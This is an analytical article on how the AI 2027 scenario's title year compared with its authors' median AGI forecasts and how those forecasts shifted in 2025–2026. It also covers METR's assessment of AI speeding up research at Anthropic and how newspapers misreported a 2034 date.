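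AI 2027 put the caveat in its first footnote, attached to the "best guess" sentence. Kokotajlo later cited this footnote as the place where the site disclosed that his median was later than the story's year. The footnote was in the right place, since anyone who wondered what "best guess" meant could open it. But the main text made sense without it, and the PDF foreword has no footnote about timelines. The foreword does call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, which is closer to what most of the team believed than the title is.

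The summary table in the timelines supplement gave the all-things-considered median forecasts of Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch for a superhuman coder, but it had no column for Kokotajlo. The team's most widely circulated chart showed the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which gave earlier dates than Lifland's own forecast. Lifland later said that the team hadn't had time to make a similar chart of their all-things-considered views, and that using this one was perhaps a mistake because it made their timelines look faster than they were. But he noted that Kokotajlo's median, in early 2028, was a little earlier than the chart's late 2028.

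Alexander's launch post was the clearest account. He asked whether the authors really thought things would move so fast, answered "Sort of no", and explained the gap in one paragraph. But readers who followed a link to AI 2027 had no reason to look for the explanation on his personal blog. Kokotajlo had also written about his new median in a short forum post and on Twitter, and he said he had explained the difference between median and mode to the journalist Kevin Roose in an interview.

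The authors therefore did not hide the gap, and a curious reader could have found it within minutes. But most people who read only the main text or heard only the title would have missed it. Lifland considered the first footnote "decently prominent", but accepted that the team perhaps should have signalled the point more strongly. He worried that heavier caveats would have damaged the team's credibility with readers who aren't used to caveats. Kokotajlo said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

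## How the authors' forecasts moved from April 2025 to November 2026

In the nine months after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later. They then moved them earlier during 2026, and by November the whole team thought AIs would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The table gives the two men's all-things-considered medians. AGI here means TED-AI. An Automated Coder (AC) is easier to build, so its dates are earlier.

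| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | | |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | | |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

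The AGI medians up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's record of its own forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that these medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier, and subtracting that gives the approximate dates for April 2026. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 at publication was for AGI, while his August 2026 forecast of November 2027 was for AC, so the two aren't directly comparable.

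### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Lifland was the first to change his forecast, moving it from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He cited corrections to the team's April timelines model, made after a critique by the blogger titotal, and new evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools were slowing programmers down. METR had found this effect among experienced developers using early-2025 tools, although newer tools speed them up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The April model had assumed that AI would help along the way, so the remaining steps would take longer without that help.

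In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2028 to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with the case for later dates in Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on GPT-5. In November, he said that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the story, and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Kokotajlo's median moved by more than two years. The passage of time alone would have moved a 2028 median by a few months at most over that period, so it explains very little of the change.

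### The AI Futures Model

In November 2025, Lifland moved his forecast again, to 2035, based on early results from a new model. The model, which the AI Futures Project released in December, combines the separate timelines and takeoff forecasts of April 2025 in one simulation.

The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power that goes into training an AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that makes its algorithms twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying any chips. A forecaster has to decide how much effective compute an AC would need. In the original version, she did this using METR's time horizons. She chose the length of coding task that an AC must be able to complete and worked out how much more effective compute AIs would need to get there. In the simulation, AIs then take over more of the coding and later more of the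 choice of experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms and brings the next milestone closer.

The new model gave later dates than the April models, mainly because in it AI sped up research less before coding was fully automated. In January 2026 Lifland put his AC median about 1.5 years later than the model's. He put his AGI median about 1.5 years earlier than the model's because he thought its takeoff was too slow. The model left out AIs that improve chips and AIs that automate the wider economy. His adjustments reduced the gap between the AC and AGI medians from about six years to about three.

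At least half of Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 therefore came from a change of forecasting model rather than from AI progress in 2025.

### Why they moved earlier in 2026

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues listed all concern time horizons. METR's new version of its measurements showed a faster trend, and the newest models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens ten doublings from 55 months to 40. Lifland cut his estimate to 4.5 months.

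Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. The required horizon is much harder to check than the doubling time, because nobody can measure an AC's horizon until one exists.

The authors also cited demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies expected automated research even sooner than the authors did, and had become more insistent about it. The authors gave these views little weight because many other researchers expected a later date.

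In August they tried to depend less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. So the authors added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC needs, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift among their programmers. Each author then chose how to weight the three methods. All three gave similar dates for AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging.

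They preferred the uplift method, because people disagree much less about the uplift an AC would provide than about its time horizon. But the method needs an estimate of how fast uplift is growing, and the data for that are poor. In surveys, Anthropic employees reported that their coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Some of this growth came from one unusually capable model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

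He also thought the employees probably overestimated their uplift. If they always exaggerate by a similar amount, their answers can still show how fast uplift is growing. METR's study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in an experiment that might make them work without it.

The August update moved Kokotajlo's AC median about seven months earlier and Lifland's about six. The authors described this as a slight change and said they felt somewhat more confident because their methods and evidence had improved.

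### Comparing the pace of events with the story

The authors also graded AI 2027 by comparing actual benchmark scores, data centre construction, revenue and other measures with the values in the story. They combined the results into a pace of progress, where 100% means events are exactly on schedule. They put the pace at about 65% early in 2026, about 75% later, and 70–90% in August.

In the story, the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If events go 65% as fast, it would take 23 ÷ 0.65, or about 35 months, and arrive around March 2028. The table includes the same calculation for superintelligence, which the story puts in December 2027.

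| Pace compared with the story | Superhuman Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 70% | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| 75% | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 90% | May 2027 | March 2028 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues used the 65% figure in the same way and concluded that AC would arrive in 2028 if the pace held. The August range is compatible with Kokotajlo's median of November 2027, but even its slow end gives a date two years before Lifland's.

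This method is weak because it treats very different kinds of progress as one. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, in the authors' own grading, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue had reached 80%. It argued that the 65% came mostly from measures with no direct connection to what AIs can do in the real world. The authors' side replied that AI companies' revenue had kept growing and was now above the story's prediction.

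Uplift matters most for the second half of 2027 in the story, when AIs do more and more of the research and progress accelerates. If uplift is far behind, the later events should be delayed by more than the average pace suggests, though they could come sooner if it catches up.

### What the August dates assume

Lifland and colleagues made their August forecasts conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible", and called this a clarification. But in January the AI Futures Project had described its all-things-considered forecasts simply as forecasts of what would happen in the world. Such forecasts should include the chance that governments or companies slow AI down.

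This could account for a good part of Kokotajlo's move between April and August. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown that delays AC by many years. Her median with that possibility included is the date by which her no-slowdown forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of the remaining 80% is 50%. On the lognormal curve that fits Kokotajlo's August dates, that date is in early April 2028, between four and five months after his stated median, while his whole move since April was about seven months.

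Some of the seven-month change in his forecast may have come only from no longer allowing for slowdowns. The August figure ignores them, so it is comparable with the earlier figures only if he was already ignoring them in April.

The condition also makes the August forecasts harder to test, because they won't have been wrong if AI companies slow down and no AC arrives in 2027. A slowdown has become a serious possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

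### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR's staff saw internal test scores, data on computing power and much else that outsiders rarely see. They also held about fifteen interviews with employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

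METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released.

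Bot Mutiny reported that METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. The Anthropic figure may be higher because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR listed an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the change.

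METR guessed that AI was now responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

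Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

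Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

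METR also examined Anthropic's claim in August that its models had not crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which is roughly the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

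### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling productivity

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts, explained the calculation in three steps.

Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

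Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's best guess for the present was about 10, with a lot of uncertainty.

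Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a similar figure, reporting that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, because their figure comes from informal polls and interviews, which METR found hard to interpret. Her estimate also depends heavily on her assumption about how strongly computing power limits experiments.

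### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They stated the condition only for the SAR forecast, but the two forecasts are consistent only if it also applies to TED-AI.

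If every author gives SAR more than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, all their medians for it are no later than that. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland must have moved much further, because his August median for AC alone was January 2030. A SAR has to be able to do the coding as well as the rest of the research, so his AC median must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

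The team's forecast for TED-AI is less dramatic. It gives a 35% to 65% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, which leaves open whether TED-AI is more likely to arrive by then or later. Kokotajlo's own estimate from April 2025, about 40%, falls within that range.

METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measured 1.9. That was five months ahead of the story, whereas the authors' earlier grading had put uplift far behind it. Even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive of the three in August, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

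Either something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.24, which would be much less surprising. The authors mostly accepted METR's estimate and looked for flaws in their model, but they reached no strong conclusion.

They then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR |
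|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AIs' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own algorithms | Sometime in 2027 |
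| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the dates are in 2027, but nearly all the methods rely on recent data about Anthropic, either from METR or from the company and its employees. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be temporary or smaller than the data suggest, several of these dates will move together.

The February 2027 date needs particular caution. The authors got it by running their existing model and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one in 25 simulations had reached 1.7x by November. Those that had were unusual, often with AIs whose research taste already matched a typical human researcher's. The authors got later dates when they also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, which ruled out many of the fastest-growing simulations.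 They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change their main conclusions.

### Disputes over the update

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, agreed that progress was accelerating but didn't think the report should have surprised anyone. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Zvi thought people who changed their forecasts a lot in November were probably right to, but must have been making a mistake before. This criticism applies more to the authors' August forecasts than to their new ones.

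It is also unclear whether the trend itself became steeper. Anthropic's released models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no other change in speed. Zvi considered this a valid argument until METR added the unreleased models, which didn't fit it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than a single change of slope suggests. A forecaster extending the line would expect growth to continue at the new rate, but the jump might never happen again.

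In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepted that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, because AIs were already better at research and improving faster. He was less sure about what happens afterwards. Research had roughly doubled in speed without running out of computing power for experiments, which he took as evidence against this limit being very strong, though it could still become important later. His argument supports an earlier SAR more than an earlier superintelligence.

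The author Ramez Naam disagreed more fundamentally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that benchmarks exaggerate what AIs can do because each task has to be automatically scorable, which favours clear, self-contained problems over the messy work that people do in companies. He cited data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of OpenAI research tasks that AIs could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply, and the gap was widening.

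This is a serious objection to forecasts that extrapolate time horizons, including those behind the authors' April update. It is also relevant to METR's report, in which METR measured well-specified tasks and was less certain about broader ones. But records of everyday use are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI. The length of those tasks therefore depends on the employees' habits and trust as well as the AI's abilities.

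Naam and METR were also studying different companies. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had released less detailed figures than OpenAI, but the case for a SAR in 2027 depends mainly on Anthropic. AI may have been speeding up research there much more than at OpenAI or Google. Anthropic has promised a report on the speed of its progress, and data on the real research tasks its AIs complete would help settle the question.

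## How newspapers reported the date

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Newspapers that month gave a different date, 2034, and several reported that a leading expert had pushed back the predicted end of the world.

The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December. The Guardian covered it under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the business magazine Inc ran their own stories, and trade publications and news sites in other languages soon followed.

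### The Guardian, the Independent and the retellings

The Guardian told its readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors expected later dates. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article that credits the Guardian, repeats both points. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian article that also credits the Guardian, keeps the words "most likely". Both articles quote Kokotajlo's post on X, which said that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". Anyone who read that far could work out that the authors had not simply expected AGI in 2027.

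The same readers learned that superintelligence was now forecast for 2034. Compared with 2027, that looks like a seven-year delay, which is hard to reconcile with "a bit longer".

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also described 2027 as the most likely year for automated coding, and made clear that extinction was only one of the scenario's outcomes. But its account of the change in the forecast is confusing. It reported a delay of about three years, a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, and Kokotajlo's prediction of "around 2030", without explaining that his prediction was for AGI. It also used his post to explain the December model, although he wrote the post in November, before the model came out, and was comparing real events with the scenario.

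The quotation in the Independent's headline came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who told the newspaper that he disagreed with the scenario's timeline. He said that AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe. The headline left out this condition and put his words next to "doom timeline", so he appeared to endorse the forecast.

Much of the other coverage seems to have come from a single article. Sheridan's Inc article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, who thought AIs would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen. The same comment appears in the Romanian and Croatian retellings, and in *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, from the Croatian technology site Bug. *former openai researcher pushes back agi timeline*, a trade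 press article in Capacity, cited "reporting from multiple outlets". The outlets may all have been repeating one mistake, though a reader who saw 2034 in five places might have taken the repetition as confirmation.

The retellings also introduced errors. Ekonomim's *Kritik uyarı*, a Turkish article that credits another Turkish outlet, says Kokotajlo wrote that the team's timelines "were already long". He had written that they were longer than 2027, so the article left out the one comparison that could have corrected readers. Antena 3 changed the story's extinction date from mid-2030 to the mid-2030s, perhaps because the two differ by a single letter in English. Capacity called 2027 a "central estimate", which usually means a median or mean, but the authors considered it only the most likely year.

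### Headlines about human extinction

Several headlines dated the end of humanity to 2027. AI 2027 places extinction in mid-2030, and only in one of its two endings. Trade publications also wrote about extinction rather than coding. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had a subheading about a "doomsayer" rethinking the timeline for humanity's end, and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) had one about a "doomer scenario".

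| Article | Headline or subheading, in English | Dates in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan, for Inc | An expert predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027 | End of the world in April 2027; superintelligence now in 2034 |
| Bug | He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027 | Superintelligence now in the early 2030s, and later in the article in 2034 |
| tportal | He warned of the end of the world by 2027 | Automated coding most likely in 2027; extinction by mid-2030 in one version of the story |
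| TechCentral.ie | Doomer scenario pushed back to 2030 | Superintelligence now in 2034 |

The headline of tportal's article is off by three years, but the text gives the correct date. In Sheridan's article, the error is in the text too. In the story, superintelligence is still eight months away in April 2027, and extinction is more than three years away. Bug seems to have confused the new date for automated coding, in the early 2030s, with the new date for superintelligence. If "doomer scenario" means extinction, TechCentral.ie's subheading describes no delay, because the story had already put extinction in 2030.

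The AI Futures Model forecasts what AIs will be able to do. In the story, whether humanity survives also depends on the AIs' goals and on a committee vote, which the model leaves out. The December forecasts had no date for extinction, and some outlets treated this as news. Bug put the words "AI destruction is no longer predicted" above part of its article, and tportal reported that the authors had left such predictions out of the new version.

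Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo now didn't know if or when AI would destroy humanity. Kokotajlo hadn't claimed to know in April 2025 either, when AI 2027 came out with one ending in which AI destroys humanity and one in which it doesn't. In its January reply to the coverage, the AI Futures Project repeated its warning that superintelligence might be built soon and that people should prepare.

### The errors the authors listed

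In that reply, the authors named the articles and sorted their mistakes into three groups. They accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027. The accusation is clearly fair in Inc's case. The Mirror promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left" before the end of humanity, but a forecast with an 80% range of several decades cannot give an exact date.

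The accusation is less convincing against the Guardian, which included the words "most likely" and mentioned the later dates. But the phrase may not have helped much, because many readers will take it to mean "probably". The authors had used the same phrase in the note on their own front page, without giving a probability.

They also objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had compared the old modal year with a single median-parameter run of the new model. The Washington Post had also compared the old modal year with the new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X. This was a much smaller mistake, because it used his own forecast and exaggerated the change only by the gap between his old mode and his old median, about a year.

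The 2034 forecast came from a run of the model that used Lifland's inputs. The model's website showed this run by default, and the AI Futures Project complained that the same four newspapers had presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The complaint also applies to Inc, where Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034. It is weaker against the Independent, which attributed 2034 to the group's new modelling and "around 2030" to Kokotajlo.

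The date of 2034 wasn't Lifland's median for superintelligence either. His median for AGI was January 2035, and superintelligence is the harder milestone, so his median for superintelligence must have been later than 2034. The date was also earlier than the median of the model's simulations. Lifland had set his AGI median about a year and a half earlier than the model's, which puts the model's at around mid-2036. A run that reaches superintelligence in 2034 is therefore well over a year faster than the model's median with Lifland's inputs.

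Many articles also compared dates for two different milestones. They gave 2027 as the original date for automated coding and 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. AI 2027 places these events only nine months apart, so they were easy to treat as one. The new forecasts put automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence some years later. Comparing the old coding date with the new superintelligence date overstates the delay, because it includes the years AI needs to get from one milestone to the other.

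### How two and a half years became seven

The project's record of its forecasts allows a fairer comparison. Where it gives only a year, the authors use the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of 2028 becomes mid-2028. His median later moved to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. Lifland's AGI median moved three and a half years, from mid-2031 to January 2035.

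With the same convention, the apparent seven-year delay for Kokotajlo breaks down as follows.

| Change | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From his most likely year for AGI to his median for AGI, both in April 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| From his median for AGI in April 2025 to his median in January 2026 | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 |
| From his median for AGI to a single run for superintelligence with Lifland's inputs | December 2030 | 2034 | About 3.5 |
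| Total | 2027 | 2034 | 7 |

Only the middle row shows Kokotajlo changing his forecast, and it accounts for little more than a third of the total. In the last row, which is the largest, the forecaster, the milestone and the statistic all change.

These figures are approximate. Kokotajlo's median moved by almost three years if his "2028" meant January of that year, and by about two if it meant December. Lifland's could have moved by three to four years, but even four is far less than seven.

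The newspapers were still right that the authors now expected AGI later. Two and a half years is a large change for a forecaster to make in nine months, especially when his original median was only about three years away. The change would have been newsworthy even with the correct figures.

### What the authors conceded and changed

The AI Futures Project said it was wrong to compare its old mode with its new median, but called the comparison "tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Journalists could have learned that 2027 was not the median from the note that Kokotajlo and colleagues had added to AI 2027's front page in November, but they would have had to look elsewhere for the numbers they needed.

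The authors had also heard from people other than journalists who couldn't tell how the authors' views and their model's outputs had changed since AI 2027, and gave this as a further reason for the post. The post shows their old and new forecasts side by side, with separate entries for modes, medians and median-parameter runs, and includes a history of both men's AGI medians going back to 2018.

They also changed the model's website to show a run with Kokotajlo's inputs by default. The old page had stated in its top left corner that the inputs were Lifland's, which the authors considered clear. The change was still sensible, since a journalist writing about Kokotajlo will probably look for his name and copy the first date she sees. But it fixes only one of the errors, because the page still opens with the model's output, which can differ from Kokotajlo's all-things-considered forecast.

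The team had less success getting the articles corrected. According to a comment in an online discussion of the post, they wrote to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. Another reader advised them to write directly to the journalists and their editors.

### The figure of 2034 in October

The clarification was soon out of date because the authors' forecasts began to move earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues opened their April update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and their forecasts moved earlier again in August.

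Yet on 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the website Auton AI News, that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. The January articles had mostly left readers to infer something like this from two mismatched dates, but Voss stated it outright. Voss treated Kokotajlo's most likely year as his median, superintelligence as AGI, and a run with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's forecast.

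The headline also used the present tense, nine months after the event. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been about mid-2029 since April, roughly five years earlier than the headline's 2034. Even Lifland's was now earlier, at about mid-2033. A reader of Voss's article would have thought Kokotajlo was becoming steadily less worried about the near future, when he had been growing more worried for most of the year.

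### Reports of the return to 2027

Four weeks later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published their update under a title ending "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This time their own title was easy to misread. It left out the condition that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. "After all" also suggests a return to an earlier forecast, although the new forecast was stronger than the one behind AI 2027.

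In April 2025, the forecast had 2027 as only the most likely year for AGI. Now every author thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Someone who reads only that the forecast is "back to 2027" will miss this change.

The opening paragraphs were much easier to report accurately than the January material. They defined the milestone, gave Kokotajlo's previous and new forecasts for it, and included the condition missing from the title. Journalists didn't need to consult an old supplement or choose between several outputs on a website.

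*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, appeared two days later and got nearly all of this right. Its headline said that a superhuman AI researcher "may" arrive the following year. The text gave the milestone, the condition and Kokotajlo's earlier forecast of a 50% chance before 2029. It also reported that METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a subjective guess, and that METR had removed the evidence for one of its conclusions from the public report.

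As in January, however, the summary line that most people would see, in search results and link previews, was less accurate than the article itself. It wrongly reported that the forecast date for the superhuman researcher was now five months earlier. In the authors' post, five months is how far the AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo had brought his forecast forward by at least a year, from an even chance by the end of 2028 to a better than even chance by the end of 2027.

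It is less clear whether the return to 2027 reached as many people as the delay had. The January story appeared in at least four national newspapers and magazines in Britain and the United States, and was also reported in Romanian, Croatian and Turkish. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the November update within two days, and bloggers who write about AI quickly responded to it. The number of articles this soon after publication would be a poor measure of how many people eventually heard of the update.

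In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The authors thought automated AI research would probably arrive that year, but they had not forecast full superintelligence by then.

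## What critics said about the date, and the authors' replies

Some critics had read AI 2027 more closely than the newspapers had. The blogger titotal published a long critique of its timelines model in June 2025, and correctly said near the start that 2027 was not any author's median year. Other critics complained about the title, or about how often the authors changed their forecasts. These complaints are independent of one another, so a misleading title, for example, would not mean that the model was bad.

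### The title

In November 2025, Kokotajlo posted on X that events were moving somewhat slower than in the story, and that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it. Some readers hadn't known about the longer timelines, including a White House adviser who felt misled.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, took the post as an admission of defeat. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. He thought there was only a very small chance that events would go exactly as described. That chance is very small for any story told month by month, including one set in 2035.

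Marcus was roughly right that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. If the decade ends in 2029, a median of about 2030 puts a little over half the probability after it. But although Marcus objected to a confident date, he also made the confident claim that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and "never was". Nothing in Kokotajlo's post supports that claim. Early in 2026, when Kokotajlo's median was at its latest, Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

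The authors' main defence was that they had disclosed the gap between the scenario's date and their medians. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a discussion that followed titotal's critique, Kokotajlo quoted the scenario's first footnote, which said "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and described the scenario's date as something like the authors' mode. Speaking from memory, he conceded that the footnote did not give his own median of 2028. It also referred to a single median, although Lifland's was 2031, so readers could not tell whether "somewhat longer" meant one year or four.

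On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that moved this information into the main text, so someone who reads only the front page can now learn that the title year was not a median. The note kept the words "somewhat longer" but also links to their latest forecasts.

Some readers also wanted a new title. Kokotajlo replied that he shared their worry, but that renaming the scenario seemed to have large downsides as a way to draw attention to something the authors had been saying since the beginning. He added that "maybe we just need to suck it up and do it". He preferred to publish several scenarios, including an "AI 2032" based on Lifland's median, so that no single year would represent the whole team.

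The team chose the title AI 2027 by an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", modelled on the title of his successful 2021 post about 2026. His second was "Crunchtime 2027", and his third, which left out the year, was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions with colleagues had convinced him that the title should be short and include the number 27. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than AI 2027. The web address proposed for that option still contained 2027, and another reader pointed out that the story spends only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like.

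One commenter thought the title hardly mattered, because nobody would hold it against the authors if AI had visibly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it hadn't. This leaves out the case in which AI still looks ordinary at the end of 2027 and takes off in 2029. People would then think the authors had been wrong during the two years when their warning was most useful.

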